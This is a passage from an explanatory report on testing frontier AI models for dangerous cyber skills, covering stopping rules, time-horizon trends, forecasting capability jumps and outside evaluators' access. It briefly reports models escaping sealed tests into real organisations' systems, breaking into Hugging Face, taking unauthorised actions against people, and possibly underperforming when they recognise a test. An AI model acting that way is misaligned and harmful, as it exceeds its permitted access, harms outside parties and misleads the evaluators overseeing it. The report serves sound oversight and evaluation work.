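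$$g = \frac{S(B) - S(B/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

If the score goes from 40% to 42% over the last doubling, *g* is 6.6 and the testers should continue. The rule is strict. With 100 tasks and five runs of each, testers can stop only if at most one of the 500 runs succeeds in the second half of the budget. While the curve is still rising, the score is a lower bound on what the model can do. AISI is working on a similar rule, based on whether a model has stopped solving new tasks. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as solved only if the model succeeds in at least two runs, to exclude lucky successes.

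A curve can also be flat because the model has stopped trying, so testers need to check why the runs ended. A model's judgment of what is impossible is unreliable. In experiments by Kang and colleagues, when a DeepSeek model judged a step of an attack impossible, it went on to achieve that step in the same run about one time in ten. But extra turns eventually add little. The same model gained an average of 1.57 of the 16 abilities on the test between turns 101 and 200, and only 0.04 between turns 501 and 600.

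Evaluators can judge whether a budget was realistic by comparing it with the cost of a human expert. At an assumed $100 an hour, an expert's 20 hours on The Last Ones would cost $2,000, while a long run with Claude Opus 4.6 costs $85, about 4% of that. An attacker willing to pay an expert could afford a larger budget or many more attempts, so failure at $85 is weak evidence of what such an attacker could do.

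AISI and Irregular suggest that testers who are short of money look at how the cost per success changes with the budget. The cost is high at first because hardly any run succeeds, then falls, then rises again as the money goes into hopeless runs. The budget at which it is lowest is sensible for routine tests but too low for ruling out a danger, because an attacker who badly wants a particular target will keep paying after the cost per success has started to rise.

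Finally, a second team should try to beat the score with its own prompts and software, without seeing what the first team did. If it does much better, the first team stopped too soon. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.2-Codex acknowledges that other software and methods might be needed to find the model's upper limit on long attacks. A model may also perform below its ability when it recognises a test, so a poor result is weaker evidence that it lacks the capability.

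A test that finds no sign of a capability can also become outdated when much better agent software appears or prices fall sharply. Testers should keep their tasks and settings so they can rerun older models when this happens. Retesting open-weight models matters even after a newer version comes out, because people can keep using the old one.

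## Reading trends and recognising a jump

One test result shows what a model can do at the time of the test. A series of results can also indicate roughly when later models will reach a dangerous level of capability, so defenders can start preparing before any such model exists. Testers can extend the trend in past results or use small models to predict how well a larger one will do. Both methods predict average performance across many tasks better than performance on the particular dangerous task a defender is worried about.

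### From test results to a time horizon

The best-known trend is in models' time horizons. Kwa and colleagues introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) because benchmark scores are a poor guide to what a model could do in practice. They found that the leading models' time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

METR first works out how long each task takes a skilled person. It pays experienced engineers to attempt most of the tasks, averages the times of those who succeed, and uses estimates where it has no reliable times, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The model then attempts each task several times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure.

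Next, METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time *t*:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}}$$

Here *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The fit picks the values that make the observed successes and failures most probable. The horizon for any other success rate *p* follows from the same curve:

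$$H_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose *h* is 12 hours and *β* is 0.6, which is close to what METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply. The curve then predicts these success rates:

| Time a skilled person needs | Model's predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 6 minutes | 95% |
| 1.2 hours | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |

The same model therefore has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of just over one hour, and a reader who confuses the two will misjudge the horizon by a factor of ten.

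A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and AI agents usually finish them several times faster. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length. METR found that GPT-5, with a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model may therefore already be able to do a dangerous task that is much longer than its horizon.

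### What a doubling time implies

The last step is to plot the horizons of the leading models against their release dates. If the horizon doubles every *D* months, its logarithm rises in a straight line:

$$\log_2 H(t) = \log_2 H_0 + \frac{t-t_0}{D}$$

The horizon then grows by a factor of 2^(12/*D*) in a year and takes *D* × log₂(*H*\*/*H*₀) months to rise from *H*₀ to a threshold *H*\*. The table applies these formulas to the main published estimates, using a rise from 2 hours to 12 hours as the example.

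| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Time from 2 hours to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025, cyber tasks | 8 months | 2.8 times | 21 months |
| METR, software tasks since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 17 months |
| AISI, February 2026, cyber tasks | 4.7 months | 5.9 times | 12 months |
| METR, software tasks since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 11 months |
| AISI's fit to METR's 80% horizons since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times | 11 months |
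| METR, software tasks since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 8 months |

METR's three figures, all for 50% success, come from its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). They differ mainly because they cover periods that start in different years, and progress was faster in later years. Using the whole series since 2019 gives a defender a steadier trend line, but its pace is probably slower than the field's current one. The series since 2024 follows recent progress more closely but includes fewer models.

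An exponential trend is an assumption, but it fit METR's data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a faster-than-exponential curve did. Progress must level off at some point, but METR had seen no sign of this. Until the data show a slowdown, S-shaped curves with almost any ceiling can fit them, so such curves are no use for forecasting.

### AISI's revisions

AISI had to revise its forecast for cyber skills several times within about a year. Its method resembles METR's, but uses only cyber tasks and normally reports the time horizon for 80% success. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was every 4.7 months, counted from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. Over two years, the horizon would grow eightfold at the first rate and 34-fold at the second.

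The February estimate did not depend on any one model. When AISI left out each model in turn, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But this check can't detect an error that affects all the models, such as a mistaken estimate of how long a task takes people. AISI had timed experts on only a little over a third of its tasks.

Then Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out well above both trend lines. At AISI's usual token budget, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. Nine months later, the horizon would have been 35 minutes with an 8-month doubling time, or an hour with a 4.7-month doubling time. AISI estimated the frontier horizon in mid-2026 at about two hours, about twice what even the faster trend would give. The comparison is approximate because Sonnet 4.5 may not have been exactly on the trend.

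In May, AISI wrote that it could not yet tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. In December, its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described "a rapid advance in cyber capability since April 2026", and The Jakarta Post quotes AISI's statement that there is no evidence that the acceleration will slow. The Zero Energy result comes from a single network, so it doesn't give a new doubling time, but it makes it much less likely that the spring jump was isolated.

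CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports that AISI also acknowledged that progress in 2026 had been faster than its forecasts, even though it kept raising them all year. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, about as many revisions would have gone down as up. A run of errors in one direction usually means the method adjusts too slowly, for instance because it fits a single straight line to a trend that is getting steeper. A forecaster in that position should raise the next forecast by more than the latest result seems to justify.

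### Why long horizons are unreliable

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR had too few long tasks. None of its roughly 230 tasks was longer than 30 hours, and only 31 took people eight hours or more. METR had human times for just five of those 31.

If a model succeeds at most of the long tasks, there are few failures to show where its success rate drops. The fitted curve then depends heavily on the rest of the data, sometimes with strange results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was now strictly better. The occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, so it reached 50% at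 a longer task length.

The analysis tried several other reasonable choices on the same model.

| Choice | Opus 4.6's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 12 hours |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | 9 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours |
| No task counted as longer than 8 hours | About 10 to 11 hours |
| Rough correction for errors in task lengths | About 8 hours, possibly anywhere from 5 to 12 |

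The horizon was lower on private tasks almost entirely because they left out a handful of public AI research tasks, which Opus 4.6 nearly always solved and its predecessor rarely did. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and Opus 4.6 is generally good at this type of task, so the scores were probably genuine. Still, these few tasks had added nearly five hours to the horizon. The last correction is necessary because the longest estimates of task length are the most likely to be too long.

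The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, though the models had not changed. METR's 95% interval for the new figure is 107 to 161 days, or a fivefold to elevenfold increase per year. In March 2026 METR also corrected a mistake that had made its curves too shallow, and the correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. That is only a third of a doubling, so it would lengthen the 89-day estimate by a few days.

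*How to game the METR plot*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that a developer could have raised its model's horizon in 2025 by training on work similar to METR's tasks, perhaps without meaning to. The leading models then had horizons of one to four hours, and METR had only 14 tasks in that range, on topics that were public. One reader replied that the evidence for exponential growth also includes the previous six years and similar trends in other data. This defends the trend well, but it doesn't help much with a suspected jump, because a jump begins as a single new point.

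For Opus 4.6, METR found that most of these choices left the result inside its confidence interval, which often spans a factor of two in each direction. At a doubling time of four months, a factor of two is four months of progress, about the whole lead a defender against cyberattacks can count on. Comparisons between models are a little more precise, because a task that is unfair to one model is probably unfair to the others. Even so, METR (2026) warns that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

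A trend also applies only to the kind of task that produced it. METR found that horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software work. Horizons in several other fields grew at similar rates to those in software, so a defender can cautiously apply the software doubling time to other fields, but not the software horizon.

### Predicting a large model from small ones

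A developer can get a warning before it trains a large model at all. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI described how it predicted GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It registered the prediction before GPT-4's training was complete. The method assumed that the average logarithm of the success rate follows a smooth law in training compute *C*:

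$$-\,\text{mean}\left[\ln(\text{success rate})\right] = \alpha\, C^{-k}$$

Suppose the negative natural log of the success rate, averaged over a set of problems, is 3 for a small model and halves with every tenfold increase in compute. If all the problems are equally hard, success rises from 5% to 22%, then 47%, then 69%. Someone who saw only the first and last of these models would call the change a jump, but the power law would have predicted it.

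The forecast was very accurate for most of the problems, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. But OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems because the method needs small models that succeed at least occasionally, and their success rates on those problems were too low to measure. Success rates on tasks that require dangerous capabilities are usually also too low to measure when early warning would be most valuable.

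Outsiders rarely have a series of small models from a leading developer. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto proposed a way around this in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), using about 100 models that were already public. They found that a few underlying factors explain most of the differences in the models' benchmark scores. Within a family *f* of related models, such a factor *S* rises with the logarithm of training compute, and the score on a harder task follows an S-shaped curve in *S*:

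$$S = \theta_f \log C + \nu_f, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(aS+b)}}$$

Model families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability, which *θ* and *ν* capture, but they share the second curve. Testers can therefore fit that curve on weak models from many developers and apply it to a strong one, even if they don't know its training compute. Ruan and colleagues used this method to predict several supposedly sudden abilities from smaller models. They also predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from simpler, non-agentic tests.

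The method still needs some weak models that do slightly better than chance. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues tried to create such models by training small models further on the task in question. These models began to succeed at a smaller scale than models given only a prompt, and at an even smaller scale when trained on more data. By varying the amount of data, the researchers could estimate the scale at which a model would succeed with no extra training. In some cases they correctly predicted whether an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute as the largest model they had used.

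Forecasting what models could do with four times the compute could give about a year's warning, because a leading developer's largest runs become four times as powerful each year if its spending doubles and the cost of a given performance halves. For the attack on hospitals, a developer could train several small models of different sizes to turn software flaws into working attacks. If the larger ones need less and less of this training to succeed, the next full-sized model may succeed without any. The developer would have to guard these models carefully, since it would be training them to attack.

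### Where predictions for single tasks fail

Smooth laws are less common for single tasks than these successes suggest. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined existing results and found that scores followed a simple, predictable law in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely. A forecast of a particular dangerous skill is therefore at least as likely to fail as to succeed, unless results from past models already show that the skill follows a smooth law.

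Sometimes the trend even predicts the opposite of what happens. The GPT-4 report includes a test called Hindsight Neglect, which asks whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had done worse on it as they got larger, but GPT-4 did very well. On the exams that Du and colleagues studied, scores below the threshold showed no trend that could be extrapolated.

More recent tests of forecasting have had mixed results. In early 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues combined the two approaches, predicting general ability from release dates and then scores on particular tests from general ability. They expected the best agents to reach 87% on the bug-repair test SWE-bench Verified by the beginning of 2026. The leading models reached about 80%, and the Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* calls the forecast "largely on point".

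This was a respectable result for a rise that began at about 60%. However, the trend could not have shown that the test's checks were flawed, which probably kept any model from scoring much above 84% without cheating. The remaining gap may therefore reflect faulty tasks as much as slower progress.

AISI's forecast that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy underestimated the models, which is the more dangerous kind of error. The other forecast concerned the average over 500 bug repairs, while this one concerned whether any model could get through one well-defended network. A single route that the network's designers had overlooked was enough to make it wrong. Defenders should probably use trends to decide how soon to prepare, and not rely on predictions that a specific attack will stay impossible until a certain date.

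### Did Mythos Preview break the trend?

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, people disagreed about whether it was a jump or just the next step. Anthropic had made its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that added non-public tests. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Mythos #3* that earlier Claude models followed a remarkably clear line on this index, and that Mythos Preview was above it.

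Anthropic had a particular reason to look for such a break, since it could have meant that AI was speeding up AI research. It interviewed the people involved and concluded that human researchers had made the advance without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic admitted that this conclusion is the part of its case it can least support in public, because the details are sensitive, but it gave outside reviewers more information.

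The technology writer Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's figures to Epoch's public scale and compared them with other developers' models. He agreed that Mythos Preview was above the trend line for Claude models. But earlier Claude models had consistently scored well below OpenAI's, and Mythos Preview was narrowly ahead. He concluded that Anthropic had caught up and that the frontier as a whole had not accelerated.

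A new model can be further above its developer's own trend than above the frontier's. As an invented example, suppose the frontier trend puts the best model from any developer at 150 this month, and Anthropic's models normally trail it by four points. A new Claude model that scores 151 is then five points above Anthropic's own trend but only one point above the frontier's.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputed whether Naam's comparison was meaningful. One reason for caution is that Anthropic's index includes tests that Epoch's does not. Converting between them could easily add or remove a few points, and Naam's argument depends on a small difference at the top. Mowshowitz thought the comparison was meaningful but that it was better to compare Claude models with each other. Epoch's index contains tests on which Claude models are relatively weak, and Mythos Preview presumably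 has the same weaknesses. If it leads despite them, people should expect more from later Claude models than the old trend implied.

Mowshowitz also noted that Mythos Preview is larger than earlier Claude models. He thought its ability was about what one would expect from its size and the time that had passed, but that being able to use a model that large was effectively a break in the trend. This matters for forecasting because other developers can also build larger models. An improvement due to size may therefore soon appear elsewhere, while one due to a secret method could take longer to spread.

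The Frontier Model Forum argued the opposite, that the latest models were in line with long-term trends, and gave the forecast for SWE-bench Verified as its example. That forecast is good evidence about coding up to the beginning of 2026, but it can't show what happened in April. The Forum's members also include the companies that make the models.

The evidence on cyber skills is harder to explain as one company catching up. AISI's trend follows the most capable models from any developer, and new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI were well above it. The change was much smaller on software tasks. When AISI added Mythos Preview to METR's data, the doubling time fell only from 4.2 months to 4.0. This may understate the change, because METR's tasks were too short to measure the model properly.

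Mythos Preview therefore seems to have been part of a real break from the trend in cyber skills. For general ability, Naam may well have been right that most of the jump was Anthropic catching up. Defenders worried about cyberattacks could act on the break in cyber skills without first settling whether Naam was right about general ability.

### Fixing the trend beforehand

Disputes like this are easier to resolve if testers write down the trend before the next model comes out. Otherwise, people can make almost any result look normal or alarming by choosing a different starting date. METR's data alone gives doubling times between 89 and 196 days. Testers should fix the set of tasks, the success rate, the token budget, the starting date and the rule for including models. They should also decide what to do if a model reaches the ceiling of the test.

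They then need a prediction interval, the range in which a new model should fall if nothing has changed. It has to allow for both the scatter of past models around the line and the uncertainty in the line itself. With horizons measured in doublings, *n* past models and a typical distance *s* from the line, it is

$$\hat{y}(t) \pm q\,s\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}+\frac{(t-\bar{t})^2}{\sum_i (t_i-\bar{t})^2}}$$

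where *t̄* is the average release date and *q* depends on *n* and on the width of the interval.

Suppose six models came out three months apart, their horizons doubled every five months, and *s* is 0.4 doublings. The trend predicts a horizon of 60 minutes for a model released three months after the last one. For a 90% interval, *q* is 2.13 and the square root is 1.37, so the margin is about 1.17 doublings, a factor of 2.25. The interval runs from 27 to 135 minutes.

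A model would have to be almost six months ahead of the trend to fall outside this interval. That is longer than the four months that a cyber defender can count on, so waiting for a clear statistical break could use up all the time to prepare. It helps to set a lower limit for closer examination. In this example, a limit of 86 minutes would catch a model 2.6 months ahead of the trend, though about one ordinary model in five would also exceed it. Defenders should respond to a model that reaches a dangerous level even if it is exactly on trend.

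Testers should compare the new model with two trends, one for its own developer and one for the best models from all developers.

| Developer's own trend | Trend across developers | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Within the interval | Within the interval | Progress as expected |
| Above | Within | The developer is catching up, perhaps with a new method or a larger model |
| Within | Above | A steadily faster developer has moved into the lead |
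| Above | Above | A possible break in the trend |

Before evaluators call a high score a jump, they should rule out causes other than the model, such as better agent software, a larger budget or leaked tasks. Rerunning the previous model under the same conditions will usually reveal the first two. Evaluators should also expect some false alarms. If they test ten models a year on five skills, and each result has a 5% chance of exceeding the trend's predicted range by luck, they will get an average of two or three false alarms a year.

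### The cost of waiting for a second model

A second model above the trend makes luck a much less convincing explanation, especially if it comes from another developer. If each model had an independent 5% chance of exceeding the limit, both would do so only once in 400 cases. The real chance is higher because both results depend on the same tasks and the same fitted line. Different tests of the same skill would therefore strengthen the case for a real jump, even if no second model appears soon.

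Confirmation can also be slow because nobody has tested the second model. METR takes at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, and it does not evaluate every release. In early September 2026 it still had not published a time horizon for GPT-5.5, whose results in AISI's tests had confirmed the jump months earlier.

Suppose a defender has a four-month lead and testers need half a month to evaluate a new model. That leaves three and a half months for repairs. If everyone then waits two months for a second model, only a month and a half remains, less than half of the repair time. During those two months, at a doubling time of 4.7 months, the leading models' horizon also grows by about a third.

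Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on the chance *q* that the jump is real, the cost *F* of responding to a false alarm and the cost *L* of a late response to a real one. Acting immediately is better if

$$q > \frac{F}{F+L}$$

If a late response is ten times as bad as a false alarm, defenders should act once they think there is a 9% chance that the jump is real. This threshold can differ between measures. A longer set of tests costs little and can begin after the first surprising result. Taking old hospital equipment offline is expensive, so a hospital may reasonably want stronger evidence first.

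In 2026, the wait for a second model was short. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both appeared in April, and AISI reported in May that both had exceeded its trends. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and AISI reported the model's success on Zero Energy in December. According to Help Net Security, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre estimated the same day that open-weight models would have comparable skills during 2027, based on a lag of four to six months. Counted from September, that lag ends between January and March 2027. Defenders who waited for the December result had one to three months left to prepare, seven months less than those who had taken the two spring models as the start of a faster trend.

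## Getting outside testers in before release

Outsiders can't test an unreleased model unless its developer gives them access. They bring tests that the developer lacks, and the public has more reason to believe their results. But they can warn defenders in time only if they get access early, can use the model properly and are allowed to publish what they find.

### What each level of access reveals

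Testers usually work through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests to a model while the developer keeps the parameters. Developers can also offer much more than API access.

| What the tester gets | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The public interface, after release | What ordinary users can do | Anything the safeguards block |
| An early API to a near-final model | The same, days or weeks sooner | Late changes to the model |
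| A version without refusals, with its full reasoning | What people could do if they got around the safeguards; whether the model cheated | What further training would bring out |
| Permission to train the model further | What a thief with the parameters could get out of it | When the ability appeared |
| Checkpoints (copies saved during training) | When an ability appeared and how fast it is growing | How the company uses the model |
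| Internal documents and staff | How hard the developer looked, and which other models it has | Abilities that nobody inside has looked for |

The Alignment Research Center, where METR began, had too little access to GPT-4 in 2023. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes the center's conclusion that it could not reliably judge the model's risky abilities without testing the final version and doing its own further training.

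When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI provided the final version, a "railfree" version, the model's full reasoning and a guide to setting up OpenAI's agent software. The list did not include permission to train the model, so any failure in METR's tests was weaker evidence that nobody could get the model to succeed.

Testers have reason to hide their questions from developers, who could train on them, even by accident. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot by AVERI, an auditing organisation launched in January 2026, in which Google could not see the evaluator's prompts. Google DeepMind staff expect this protection to matter most in cybersecurity tests and tests by governments.

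### Who tests, and who edits the results

The British and American government institutes agreed in April 2024 to test advanced models jointly and share access to them. Late that year they published the results of joint pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. AISI, the British institute, has called its work with Anthropic and OpenAI voluntary, so a company can leave a model out. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reports that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. According to the Financial Times, the decision caused concern within AISI and the British government.

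METR also depends on cooperation. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes 15 of METR's model evaluations. METR did 12 in partnership with developers and the other three, all of Chinese models, without the companies. It published its report on o1-preview on 12 September 2024, the day OpenAI announced the model, but its report on DeepSeek-R1 came out about six weeks after the release. Cooperation probably let METR publish weeks sooner, but it gave the public no warning before the release. Before a release, a finding can help defenders only if the developer acts on it or lets the testers tell someone who can.

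The developer may also control what testers publish. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. METR had obtained better terms a few months earlier in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI. No company had the right to approve the public report, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

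However, any company could silently withdraw before approving the use of its information. Companies could also redact that information, and METR mentioned redactions only if it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had affected its judgement, and that it had left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. This admission makes the report more credible, but readers can't tell what the omitted claims were.

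### Days instead of weeks

By July 2026, testers were struggling to do thorough work before releases. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some were given days with a model instead of the weeks they once had. They often shared one API with other testers and quickly reached its usage limits.

On the Zero Energy range, for example, GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours, so a tester with five days could fit in only two such runs, one after the other. To fit in the 59 failed runs needed to rule out a 5% success rate, the tester would have to do about 30 at once, which a shared usage limit could easily prevent. At $429 a run, all 59 would cost about $25,000.

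Building the tests can cost far more. A client asked the testing company EquiStamp for a harder version of a cybersecurity test, using serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that such flaws sell for $50,000 to $100,000 each, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. For a test with 20 flaws, the flaws alone would cost $1 million to $2 million.

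Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, blamed the short testing periods, limited access and expensive tests on the voluntary system, which requires testers to stay on good terms with the companies. More money would help with the cost of tests, but it can't quickly add more testers. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. A month later, Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reported that METR was struggling to hire enough researchers.

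### When testing stops

Testing a model's cyberattack skills can cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had escaped from supposedly sealed tests and entered the systems of real organisations, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations of its models on 23 July and later resumed them.

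AISI also had an incident during a routine cyber test, when AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI later investigated why Claude Mythos 5 had pursued a software supply chain attack. In October it described the security changes it had made and the work that remained.

Stopping dangerous tests was reasonable, but rival developers keep working during a halt. If a model gains a new skill just as testing stops, a six-week halt uses up about a third of the four-month lead that a cyber defender can plan on. Defenders should therefore find out when outsiders last tested each leading developer's best model, because a lack of alarming results may mean only that nobody was testing.

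### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with roughly an employee's access. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged to do the same. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control".

The companies were less generous in negotiations. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express based on unnamed sources, said that as of 5 October both were still seeking strict control over publications. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but did not want approval rights over whole reports.

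Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun working with employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

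OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but argued that they fell well short of Altman's pledge. The agreements are for short pilots, the evaluators can't read the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits which employees the evaluators may talk to.

| Arrangement | What the evaluators can examine | What they can publish |
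|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Most of what Anthropic's risk assessors can see | Findings without a veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, six people for four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
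| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Terms not announced in detail |
| Transluce at OpenAI, for six weeks | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Nothing about models that exist only inside OpenAI |

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In October, OpenAI fired three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Either way, the dismissals may discourage other employees from speaking openly.

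For early warning of new skills, what testers examine matters as much as the access they have. OpenAI's first assessments concentrate on alignment (whether models do what their developers intend) and on safeguards. Apollo could read thousands of training records to check for disobedience without ever measuring how well the model attacks networks. METR's broader access at Anthropic gives it a better chance of noticing an unexpected ability, though nobody has yet shown that it will.

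Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that Anthropic chose its evaluators itself. They include Accenture, which Anthropic pays directly and with which it already runs a joint business group. These ties are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own requirement that evaluators should not depend on the company they evaluate.

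### Testing while a model is still in training

METR argued in January 2025 that testing before public release is not enough, because models can be dangerous before then. Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, made the same point after the Hugging Face break-in, noting that a misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests.

Earlier testing can also give defenders more time. Suppose a developer finishes training a model, uses it internally for three months, and then releases it, and open-weight models catch up four months after the release. If outsiders need a month to test the model and start on release day, defenders have three months to prepare. If outsiders start when training ends, defenders have six, provided the developer lets someone warn them.

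Testing at fixed points during training could reveal an ability sooner still, but widely spaced tests may catch a rapid improvement late. DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved suddenly at step 8,200 of 10,400. With tests after each quarter of the run, one would have come just before the jump, at step 7,800, and the next only at the end. Testers should run quick tests at regular intervals and again after any major change in the training method, such as DeepSeek's move to longer answers. Unfinished models may follow instructions badly, so a low score at a checkpoint is weak evidence that the ability is missing.

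Developers' main objection to outside testers is the risk to trade secrets. According to Reuters, they fear that embedded evaluators could take these secrets to rivals, and they have discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work or barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. METR already separates its team at Anthropic even from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, and the strictest limits information to a small group inside METR. Capability testers also need access to few trade secrets, because they can measure what a model does without knowing its architecture. The objection is stronger for reviews of how a company trained its model, because the evidence of risk may itself be a trade secret.

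Security is a more serious problem, since every outside account gives an intruder another way in. In 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to access public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Testers can reduce the risk by working on the developer's premises with its equipment, as METR's team does at Anthropic. Excluding outside testers would still leave security risks, since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own tests.

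Early tests need not delay a release much, because testers can do most of the work while training continues, though the tests do use computing power and the time of the developer's staff. If testers find something dangerous, the release should probably wait, which is a reason to find it sooner. There seems to be a strong case for testing during training and then running a shorter test at release to check the final version and its safeguards.

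### Judging a published evaluation

A reader can learn a good deal about an outside evaluation by asking these questions:

1. Which version did the testers use, and could they switch off its safeguards? If they tested an early version or one that refused dangerous requests, a low score says little about what the released model can do in determined hands.

2. Did they give the model tools and enough time to use them? OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) observes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. That would hide most of what a model could do in a long network attack.

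3. Why did they stop? If they ran out of time or reached a usage limit while scores were still rising, the result is only a lower bound.

4. Who chose what to test? OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm or add evidence to claims about capabilities and safeguards. Testers who only check a developer's claims will probably miss an ability that the developer never considered.

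5. Who could change the report or stop its publication? If a company can withdraw silently, the reports that appear may be the more flattering ones.

6. Who pays the testers, and do they have other business with the company? Donations fund METR, and it accepts no payment for its evaluations, but companies do give it free access to their models.

7. Does the evidence support the conclusion? In May 2026, METR (2026) found that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* tries to mark each place where its own conclusions depend on non-public evidence, which tells readers what they have to take on trust.

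8. When did the testing end? Four months later, the best models may already handle tasks twice as long.

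## What developers disclose about unreleased models

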